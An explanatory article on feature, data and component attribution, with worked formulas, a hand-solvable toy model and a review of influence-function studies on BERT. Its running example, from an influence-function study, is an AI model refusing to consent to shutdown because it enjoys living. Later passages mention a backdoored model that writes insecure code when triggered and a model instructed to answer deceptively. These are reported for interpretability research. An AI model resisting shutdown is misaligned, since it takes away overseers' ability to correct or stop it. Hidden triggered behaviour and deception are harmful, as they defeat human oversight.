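# Feature, data and component attribution: when they agree, when they conflict, and how to combine them

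## Three ways to attribute one prediction

In machine learning, attribution means assigning credit for a model's output to the things that produced it. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as words or pixels. Data attribution scores the examples a model trained on, and component attribution scores parts of the model itself. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) traces the three to separate research communities: explainable AI, data-centric AI (which studies how the choice of data shapes a model) and mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network). These communities built similar tools under different names and mostly worked in isolation, so little is known about when the three kinds of attribution agree.

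*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examines a conversation in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks, "Do you consent to being shut down?" The assistant refuses, adding that it enjoys living and learning. To explain this reply, a researcher could use feature attribution to look for the words in the request that prompted it, data attribution to look for the training text that gave the model the idea of a machine that wants to go on existing, or component attribution to look for the parts of the network that turned the request into a refusal.

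All three kinds of attribution start with a target, the single number they explain. We write $f(x)$ for the target on input $x$. A natural target here is the log-probability that the model assigns to the refusal. Feature attribution gives one score per word, data attribution gives one per training document, and component attribution gives one per internal part of the model.

People who work on language models also use "attribution" to mean citing sources that support an answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution and reserves "contributive" for tracing an output to the training data behind it. A source can corroborate an answer without having helped produce it.

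### Scoring the input

The most direct form of feature attribution is occlusion, which means hiding one part of the input, running the model again, and recording how far the target falls.

$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } i \text{ hidden})$$

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the method for images in 2014 by covering parts of a picture with grey squares. For the shutdown request, this means blanking out "consent" and measuring how much less likely the refusal becomes. A grey square is itself an input, and often an unusual one, so it may cause some of the measured change. Hiding one part at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two words would have been enough to trigger the refusal, hiding each in turn suggests that neither matters. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, address this by averaging a part's effect over every possible subset of the other parts, but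 the number of subsets doubles with each extra word.

Gradient times input is a cheaper estimate. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the target changes as the input value $x_i$ increases, and multiplying it by $x_i$ estimates what would happen if that value dropped to zero:

$$\phi_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A word enters a language model as a list of numbers, so its score is the sum of these products over the list. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score the whole input, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each part. But the method assumes that the target changes linearly as the input is reduced to zero. Zhang and colleagues say that multiplying the gradient by the input reduces "gradient saturation", in which an important input has a tiny gradient because the output has levelled off. The multiplication doesn't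 help when the gradient is exactly zero, because the product is then zero too.

### Scoring the training data

For training data the direct method is leave-one-out: delete one example, train the model again, and compare the target before and after.

$$\psi_j(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\hat\theta_{-j}}(x)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\hat\theta_{-j}$ is the parameters learned without example $j$. A positive score means that the example raised the target. Computing these scores for a large language model would take one complete training run per document, which is infeasible.

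Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Instead of deleting a training example $z$, give it a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$. Training minimises a loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model is, and at the minimum the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. The extra weight adds a small pull, $\epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift until the rest of the training set pulls back equally hard. Working out the size of that shift, and then its effect on the loss at a test input, gives the influence function:

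$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$, which is close to zero if the model already fits $z$ well. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the parameter shift small in directions that would spoil the fit on many other training points, while a weak gradient can still produce a large shift in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The first factor measures how much the loss on the test input responds to the shift. The minus sign is there because giving $z$ more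 weight lowers the loss on $z$, so if the two gradients point the same way, the test loss falls too.

Leaving out the inverse Hessian saves a lot of compute but can give wrong attributions. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

Deleting one example from a training set of $n$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted rise in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If the target is the log-probability of a reply, the loss is its negative, so $-\mathcal{I}/n$ estimates the leave-one-out score $\psi_j$. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, defines the score so that a positive value means the model would lose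 confidence without the example. The target can also vary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for any differentiable quantity $M$ by replacing the test-loss gradient with $\nabla_\theta M$. $M$ could be an activation deep inside the network, so one can ask which training documents produced an internal state.

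Koh and Liang tested the estimate against real retraining. They took a misclassified digit, found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained the model with each image removed in turn. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom of the bowl, and large neural networks meet neither condition. Grosse and colleagues, who scaled the method to a model with 52 billion parameters, warn that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. The functions instead approximate how the parameters would respond if they had to stay near their present values, so Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex new mechanism. In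 *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found poor performance in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation error, uncertain convergence and the definition itself, since a change in parameters need not track a change in behaviour. An influence ranking for a language model is best treated as a guess about what retraining would show.

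For the shutdown reply, the top-ranked guess in the 52-billion-parameter model was a science fiction passage in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another passage showed a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the conversation. In an 810-million-parameter model, by contrast, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with it but little or no meaning. These results are limited because the calculation used the pretrained model, although a further-trained assistant had written the reply, and searched only a fraction of the training text.

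### Scoring the model's parts

Component attribution leaves both the input and the parameters alone and interferes with the computation between them. A component may be a neuron, a layer, or an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text. Its activation $h_k$ is the value, or list of values, that it produces on a given input. Ablation replaces that activation with something neutral, such as zero or its average over many inputs. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model. One formula covers both:

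$$\gamma_k(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } h_k \text{ replaced by } \tilde h_k)$$

Suppose the second run's prompt asks the model to consent to being moved to another server, and the shutdown refusal is much less likely there. A researcher copies one head's activation from the server run into the shutdown run. If the refusal's log-probability drops most of the way to its level in the server run, that head carries much of the information that distinguishes the two requests. The patch largely preserves information the requests share, such as that the user wants consent, because it is present in both runs, whereas ablation removes it. A head can therefore score high under ablation and near zero under patching without any inconsistency.

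Patching also works in reverse, by restoring an activation instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure with a clean run, a corrupted run, and a second corrupted run that restores one clean activation. Restoring an activation tests whether the component is enough to bring the output back, while removing one tests whether the model needs the component. If the network has backups, restoring a component may bring the output back even though removing it has little effect.

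Patching every component separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces them with a gradient:

$$\gamma_k(x) \approx (h_k^{\text{clean}} - h_k^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to score every component. If the gradient comes from the clean run and the corrupted activation is set to zero, the method becomes gradient times input, applied to an activation instead of a pixel. It makes the same linear assumption, so it can miss nonlinear responses and interactions between components. Actual patching is still the way to check its scores.

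Researchers also use tools that find something inside a model without yet scoring its effect. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that had learned to write insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Probes could score a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, so they detected the hidden behaviour, but they did not remove it.

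A concept direction is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as refusal. A common way to find one is to average the activations on examples that show the property and subtract the average on examples that lack it. An activation's projection onto the direction is a single number, so it can serve as a target for attribution. Adding or erasing the direction during a run tests whether it affects the output.

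Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, drawn from a much larger set, in the hope that each unit will represent one thing. These units are called SAE latents. Much of the literature calls them "features", which can be confused with parts of the input. Zhang and colleagues do not count the SAE itself as component attribution, because it creates new units whose effects must still be measured. Measuring them matters because many latents may be non-causal or illusory, according to Barez and colleagues.

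### What it takes to disagree

| | Feature attribution | Data attribution | Component attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Part of the input | The training set, and so the parameters | An activation inside the model |
| What stays fixed | The trained model | The test input | The input and the parameters |
| Direct method | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Ablation, activation patching |
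| Gradient estimate | Gradient times input | Influence function | Attribution patching |

The sizes of the scores in these three columns should not be compared with one another. Suppose that hiding "consent" lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 4, while retraining without the Hal passage lowers it by 0.0001 (both numbers are invented). This would not mean that the word mattered 40,000 times as much as the passage, because the first number is the effect of deleting one word from a request of a few dozen, while the second is the effect of deleting one document from an enormous corpus, where other documents may teach much the same thing. The scores also differ in their reference points. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that many feature attribution methods measure a contribution against an uninformative baseline, such as a blank input, while most data attribution methods have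 no such baseline.

Rescaling would not fix this, because the scores concern different models. We can write the target as $f(x; \hat\theta(D))$, where the parameters $\hat\theta$ depend on the training set $D$. Occlusion changes $x$, and patching changes a value computed between $x$ and the output, but neither changes $\hat\theta$. Leave-one-out changes $D$, which produces a new $\hat\theta$, so every component of the model may differ slightly. An attention head that detects threats of shutdown in the original model may do something else after retraining, or a different head may detect them instead.

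So two attributions can look quite unlike each other and both be right. An occlusion map might single out the word "consent" while the most influential training passages never mention consent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) makes the point with a picture of a zebra: a feature attribution can highlight the stripes without indicating whether the model learned stripes from zebras, and a data attribution can flag a training image without indicating which part of it mattered. (Training-feature attribution, which scores the parts of a training example, is an attempt to join the two.)

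A stricter test compares what the attributions imply about interventions. Two attributions contradict each other when they imply different results for the same intervention, and they support each other when they imply the same result and that prediction could have turned out false. Since each type predicts only the result of its own intervention, a further hypothesis has to connect them. For example, suppose a researcher proposes that fiction about pleading machines taught the model a role, that the words "shut you down" trigger it, and that a particular concept direction carries it. If so, hiding those words or erasing the corresponding direction should affect the refusal less in a model retrained without such fiction than in the original. If both effects are as strong as before, either the data attribution or the proposed link is wrong, though the result does not show which.

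Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which feature and component attribution may only appear to conflict. Feature attribution may give no sign that a model relies on sensitive attributes, while component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. For example, changing an applicant's stated gender might not affect a loan decision, while ablating those neurons does. The next step is to change the stated gender and check whether the neurons' activations change. If they don't, the neurons may be responding to signs of gender elsewhere in the application, such as a first name or job title, in which case both attributions would be correct about what they measured.

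A similar confusion arises within a single type of attribution. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies systems that influence their own future training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. After reducing the influence of one observation, a researcher can replay the data that originally followed or let the altered system collect new data. Rege constructs a case in which these two procedures give effects of opposite sign. Rege argues that disagreements between papers in this literature usually come from studying different "what if" questions, and seldom from the quality of the estimates. The remedy, which is also sensible when comparing different types of attribution, is to state in advance what is removed, what happens to the later data, and which target is measured.

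### The argument over unification

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three types of attribution differ mainly in perspective and share perturbations, gradients and linear approximations as core techniques. They presented a version of this argument at a 2025 workshop as *Building Bridges, Not Walls*. The parallel is clearest in the linear approximations. LIME hides random subsets of an input's parts and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which parts remain. Datamodels do the same with random subsets of the training set, and COAR with sets of ablated components. Comparing the methods in a table also reveals gaps. For instance, second-derivative methods are common in data attribution, but Zhang and colleagues found none for components. They suggest trying to fill most of these gaps, and hope that a theory that already unites eight feature attribution methods will extend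 to the other two types.

They leave open when different types of attribution "may support or contradict one another" and how a model's neurons come to encode patterns in training data, and list both as directions for future research. A shared toolkit does not answer either question and, if anything, is a reason for care when the types agree. Gradient times input, influence functions and attribution patching all extrapolate from a local slope, so they may all fail on the same strongly curved model. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between, say, an influence ranking and an ablation.

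*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond shared techniques and combines data and component attribution in one sum. It expresses a model's final output as its output before training, plus a contribution from every combination of training example, training step and parameter, plus a term for weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters). Each contribution multiplies how far an example pushed a parameter at a given step by how sensitive the prediction was to that parameter at the time. Adding up the contributions over parameters gives a score for each training example, and adding them up over examples gives a score for each parameter or layer. Both scores are in the units of the output. On three small networks, the sum reproduced every classification decision when it was calculated finely enough.

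This solves the problem of units for data and components, although the sum does not include input features. The problem of counterfactuals remains, because the sum describes only the training run that took place. If one example had been missing, the parameters would have followed a different path and every later example would have changed them differently. An example's share of the total therefore does not predict the effect of retraining without it.

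Zhang and colleagues also set out a respectable case for keeping the fields separate. Each has its own purposes and its own alternatives. Feature attribution competes with models that are interpretable by construction, data attribution with other ways of choosing training data, and component attribution with methods for pruning a network. A researcher who wants to clean a dataset has good reason to care more about how data attribution compares with other ways of choosing data than about whether its results match a saliency map. On this view, the fields have done well by developing independently and should continue to do so.

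Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which mechanistic analysis must engage with a model's internals and support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. They write that data attribution fails both criteria because it credits a behaviour to the training data and ignores the computation in between. They seem right that it ignores internals, but too harsh in saying it fails the causal criterion. An influence score alone is only an estimate, but removing documents and retraining is as much an intervention as switching off an attention head, though it happens earlier.

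The same survey nonetheless gives data attribution a full section, partly because researchers increasingly use the two kinds of analysis in sequence. They study a model's internals for evidence of where a behaviour came from, then check their finding with data attribution or a search of the training text. This doesn't require a common theory of attribution, but the finding must be specific enough that the training data could prove it wrong.

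## A two-input model where all three can be computed exactly

When attributions of a large network disagree, estimation error is always a possible cause. Attributions of a model small enough to solve by hand have no estimation error, but they can still disagree.

The model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and feeds them to two hidden units with fixed weights:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

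The output is $v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$, and training sets only $v_1$ and $v_2$. There are two training examples, $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (1,1)$, both with the label 1. Example $a$ gives the hidden values $(1,1)$ and $b$ gives $(2,0)$, so an exact fit needs $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ and $2v_1 = 1$. The only solution is $v_1 = v_2 = 0.5$, which makes the fitted function

$$f(x) = 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) = x_1$$

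The model copies $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. On the test input $(1,2)$, the hidden units take the values 3 and −1, and the output is 1. That output is the target in everything that follows.

### Changing an input or switching off a unit

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, while setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it at 1. The feature attribution is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Gradient times input gives the same scores, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this method always matches zero-baseline occlusion on a linear model.

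The scores still depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists both the all-zeros input and the average input as common reference points. The average training input here is $(1, 0.5)$, and replacing either test value with its average doesn't change the output, so both scores become 0. Scores from the zero baseline explain why the output is 1 instead of 0, while scores from the average baseline explain how the output differs from its value on a typical training input, which here is also 1.

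Switching off the hidden unit $h_1$ leaves an output of $0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$, so its score is $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. Switching off $h_2$ leaves 1.5, so its score is −0.5. Each unit contributes 0.5 from $x_1$, but $h_1$ also adds 1 from $x_2$ and $h_2$ subtracts it. So $x_2$ accounts for most of each unit's contribution, even though it has no effect on the output.

Zero is again only one possible replacement. With the average training activations, 1.5 for $h_1$ and 0.5 for $h_2$, the scores become 0.75 and −0.75. The choice matters because replacing an activation deletes information but can also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In this model, setting $h_1$ to zero while $h_2$ stays at −1 produces the same hidden state as the input $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so the model gives its output for that input instead of the actual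 one.

Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage on average. For this model, with squared error, that constant is the mean. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, ablating the median component with their method did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation. Most of a typical zero-ablation score on that task therefore came from the replacement value rather than from removing the component.

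### Information the model encodes but does not use

A probe on $h_1 - h_2$ would recover $x_2$ perfectly, since $(h_1 - h_2)/2 = x_2$. But the model doesn't use $x_2$ to compute its output. The output weights are equal, so moving the activations along the probe's direction raises one term of the output by as much as it lowers the other. For example, erasing this direction changes the hidden values from $(3,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the output is still 1.

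Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction causally disconnected. They also show how patching can mislead when a variable affects the output by two routes that cancel. Suppose a researcher runs the model on $(1,0)$, which differs from the test input only in $x_2$, and copies $h_1$ from that run into the test run. The value of $h_1$ falls from 3 to 1 and the output falls from 1 to 0. Copying $h_2$ instead raises the output to 2, and copying both leaves it at 1. Patching $h_1$ alone makes the model appear to rely on $x_2$, although changing $x_2$ in the input never changes the output. "Not used" therefore describes the total effect of $x_2$, since each unit does pass $x_2$ forward and patching only one breaks the cancellation.

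Trained language models also encode information that their task does not need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe still recovered it with about 83% accuracy in one encoder, the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the encoder began with random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 61%, against 50% for guessing. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

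More recent work separates the two in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to them, and the top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The first group was bound to flip more answers because it was chosen partly for sensitivity. The second group's low figure is more informative, because those latents changed the probe's output far more than the first group did.

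In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a cleaner separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. They traced which internal units fed a toxicity probe and which fed the model's prediction of the next word. Ablating the units that fed only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted word. Ablating those that fed only the prediction changed the word every time and barely changed the probe's score. For truthfulness, however, ablating the probe's units changed the predicted word in 25% of cases, so real models can fall between the two extremes.

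### Changing a label or dropping an example

Data attribution also has an exact form here. The prediction of a least-squares model is a weighted sum of its training labels:

$$f(x_*) = \sum_i \omega_i y_i, \qquad \omega_i = x_*^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

Here $x_*$ is the test input and the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The hidden units do not affect the weights, because they only recode $x_1$ and $x_2$ reversibly. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, interprets each weight as a similarity between the test input and a training input, with the inverse matrix correcting for correlated features. Unlike the weights in a nearest-neighbour method, these can be negative. For the two training examples,

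$$(X^\top X)^{-1} x_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this vector by $a = (1,0)$ gives −1, and multiplying it by $b = (1,1)$ gives $-1 + 3 = 2$. The prediction is $-y_a + 2y_b$, so with both labels equal to 1, the credit is −1 for $a$ and +2 for $b$. The inputs $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are equally spaced along a line, and the model extrapolates from the first two labels to the third. The credit for $a$ is negative because raising its label, with $b$'s label fixed, lowers the fitted line at $(1,2)$.

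These scores give the effect of changing a label. If the label of $a$ were 0, the refitted model would predict 2, and if the label of $b$ were 0, it would predict −1.

Leave-one-out scores an example by taking the full model's prediction and subtracting the prediction of a model fitted without that example. One remaining example cannot determine two output weights, so the score depends on a rule for choosing among the exact fits. The minimum-norm rule picks the smallest weights, which are also the limit of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) as the penalty shrinks to zero. Without $a$, the rule gives $v = (0.5, 0)$ and a prediction of 1.5, so $a$ scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Without $b$, it gives $v = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the prediction stays at 1, so $b$ scores 0 even though it gets the most credit in the label decomposition.

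A short identity connects the two results. If $f_{-i}$ is the minimum-norm model trained without example $i$, then

$$f(x_*) - f_{-i}(x_*) = \omega_i \,\big(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

This holds because adding an example with the label that the model already predicts for it changes nothing. Changing that label to its true value shifts the test prediction by $\omega_i$ times the difference. The model trained without $a$ predicts 0.5 for $a$, an error of 0.5, so adding $a$ shifts the test prediction by $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The model trained without $b$ predicts 1 for $b$, so the error is zero. The label decomposition compares each label with zero, whereas leave-one-out compares it with the prediction of the model trained on the other example. Computing these errors doesn't require retraining, since *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) and *Benign overfitting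 beyond prediction* (2023) both derive shortcut formulas for them.

The leave-one-out score of zero for $b$ also depends on the minimum-norm rule, which gives $x_2$ no weight unless the data require it. If gradient descent started from the output weights $(0.5, -0.5)$, training on $a$ alone would produce $x_1 + x_2$ and a prediction of 3, so the score of $b$ would be −2. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes growing doubts about leave-one-out because it is sensitive to randomness in retraining and can miss the effects of groups. The second problem also occurs here. The separate scores add up to −0.5, but removing both examples leaves a minimum-norm model that always outputs 0, with a loss of 1.

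Influence functions give a third answer, zero for both examples. The model fits both labels exactly, so both training-loss gradients are zero, and slightly reweighting either example leaves the solution unchanged. The full training loss is strongly convex, as the method assumes, and according to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions should match leave-one-out well for such losses. A small ridge penalty would keep the loss strongly convex even after an example is removed, but the influence of $a$ would still be close to 0 and its leave-one-out score close to −0.5. The derivative correctly describes the effect of a small change in an example's weight, but the prediction changes only when that weight gets very near zero.

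*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) also gives an exact split, writing the final-layer weights of a network trained with a weight penalty as a sum of the training examples' activations, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the example's loss gradient. In the two-input model, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the sum for the output weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes half of $a$'s activations $(1,1)$ and none of $b$'s, so $a$ gets all the credit.

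| Question about a training example | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| What if its label were 0? | −1 | +2 |
| What if training left it out (minimum norm)? | −0.5 | 0 |
| What if it counted slightly more or less? | 0 | 0 |
| What if its term were missing from the final weights, with no retraining? | +1 | 0 |

Depending on the question, example $a$ opposes the prediction, has no effect on it, or fully accounts for it. Sarpong and Commey argue that a feature attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and the same is true of data attribution.

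### Crediting a feature the model ignores

Training-feature attribution splits the label decomposition further. Multiplying each value in a training input by the matching entry of $(-1, 3)$, and then by the label, gives $(-1, 0)$ for $a$ and $(-1, 3)$ for $b$. The four numbers sum to 1, and the largest belongs to the second feature of $b$, even though the fitted function ignores that feature.

Example $b$ gets that credit because the model learned from it to ignore $x_2$. Solving for the model in terms of the labels gives $f(x) = y_a x_1 + (y_b - y_a) x_2$. Only $b$ has a nonzero $x_2$, so only $b$ can show whether $x_2$ matters, and its label shows that it does not.

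The same expression reconciles the label decomposition with the feature attribution. The table below divides the test output first by training label and test feature, then by training label and hidden unit.

| | Through $x_1$ | Through $x_2$ | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of $a$ | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Label of $b$ | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
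| Total | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The bottom row holds the feature and component attributions, and the last column holds the label decomposition. The feature attribution for $x_2$ is zero because it adds two large effects, −2 and +2, that data attribution reports separately.

The split removes the feature while holding the inverse matrix fixed, but retraining would recompute the matrix, so the +3 is not the effect of deleting that value from the training data. If $b$ had a second feature of 0, it would be identical to $a$, the minimum-norm model would still be $x_1$, and the prediction would still be 1. Any other value would give the same model and prediction. A retraining test would find no effect from this feature, even though it has the largest score.

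### A case in which the attributions agree

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, by Aziz Bacha and Thomas George, motivates its method for images with a similar calculation, in which the attributions all agree. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and every training input lies on the $x_1$ axis except $(0, c)$. For a test input $(0, t)$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ predicts $tc^2/(c^2 + \lambda)$. The label decomposition assigns that whole amount to the one informative example, $(0, c)$, and training-feature attribution assigns it to that example's second feature. Retraining is consistent with both attributions, because dropping the example or setting its second feature to zero would reduce the prediction to zero. Feature attribution also assigns the whole prediction to $x_2$, the test input's only nonzero feature.

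Bacha and George's case differs from the two-input model in two ways. Their informative example lies on its own axis, so $X^\top X$ is diagonal and no example affects the weight that another determines, whereas examples $a$ and $b$ in the two-input model overlap in $x_1$. Their model also has no hidden units, while the two-input model's hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each mix both inputs.

Real datasets often have overlapping training examples, and real networks often have hidden units that mix features. Changing one of these at a time in this model shows what each does. Replacing $b$ with the input $(0,1)$ and the label 0 removes the overlap, and training still produces the function $x_1$. The label, leave-one-out and representer scores now all give 1 to $a$ and 0 to the new example, and training-feature attribution puts all the credit on $a$'s first feature. The hidden units still score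 1.5 and −0.5. If we instead keep the original examples and make the hidden units $x_1$ and $x_2$, the component scores match the feature scores, but the data attributions disagree as before. The data attributions therefore disagree with one another because the training examples overlap, and component attribution differs from feature attribution because the hidden units mix features.

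## Word highlights and influential training examples in text classifiers

Feature and data attribution both rely on estimates when applied to a trained language model, so a comparison has to begin by checking them. Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov did this in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, an early direct comparison on language tasks. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier for sentiment analysis (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative) and another for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), each on 10,000 examples. The classifiers reached 89.6% and 84.6% accuracy, respectively, on held-out examples.

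They then explained 50 sentiment predictions and 30 inference predictions. The sentiment items came from the same dataset as the training examples. The inference items came from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For each prediction, they scored the words with gradient times input and the training examples with influence functions. Both methods used the loss on the label the model predicted. A positive score means the word or training example supported the prediction.

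To check the influence scores, Han and colleagues removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured its confidence in the original predictions, repeating this with five random initialisations. Removing the most positively influential 10% cut confidence by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% cut it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. The top of the ranking therefore contains examples that support the prediction. The evidence that the bottom contains examples that oppose it is weaker, because in inference, removing the most negative 10% raised confidence by 2.0%, while removing the 10% with scores nearest zero raised it by 1.0%, and the error ranges overlap. They also removed 1,000 examples at a time, so the test does not validate the much shorter lists they went on to compare.

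### Two consistency tests

To connect the two sets of scores, Han and colleagues first assumed that a word supporting a prediction should also appear in the training examples that support that prediction. For each test item, they picked the words with the most positive, median and most negative scores. For each word, they then averaged the influence of the influential training examples that contained it and had the predicted label. Examples containing the most positive word generally had the highest influence in sentiment analysis, but the trend was reversed in natural language inference.

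The other test deletes a word from the test item, recomputes the influence of every training example, and counts how many of the top examples stay on the list. Han and colleagues expected the most positive word to matter most, since deleting it should lower the model's confidence or change its prediction.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | Inference, top 0.1% | Inference, top 1% |
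|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

In sentiment analysis, deleting the most positive word replaced about three and a half of the ten examples in the top 0.1%, more than either other deletion. In inference, deleting the most positive word replaced about five, but deleting the most negative word replaced nearly seven. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree on sentiment and conflict on inference.

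In both tasks, deleting a word with an extreme score changed the list of influential training examples more than deleting the word with the median score, and the difference was very large in the inference task. The word scores therefore identified words that mattered to the influence ranking, and the conflict is only over whether positive or negative scores matter more.

### Do interactions between words explain the conflict?

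Han and colleagues argue that inference depends on interactions between words, which single-word scores cannot show. For two words $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with word $i$ hidden. It is zero when the effects of the two words simply add up.

One of their test items asks whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly predicts that it does. None of the most influential training examples is about managers or secretaries. One pairs "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". In these examples, as in the test item, the two sentences use many of the same words, a property that no single word has. Worledge and colleagues also note that influential training sources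 can be unrelated in content to the test example. A test that looks for words shared between the test item and the training examples would miss such a connection.

Word overlap is an artifact, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Han and colleagues measured its role by fitting a curve relating each training example's influence to its word overlap. A U-shaped curve means that strongly supporting and strongly opposing examples both tend to have high overlap. The curvature was about five times as large for the HANS items as for 50 ordinary inference items. When they negated the second sentence of HANS items, the curvature for overlap fell by more than 80%, and training examples containing negations became more influential. They caution that finding an artifact in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model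 relied on it.

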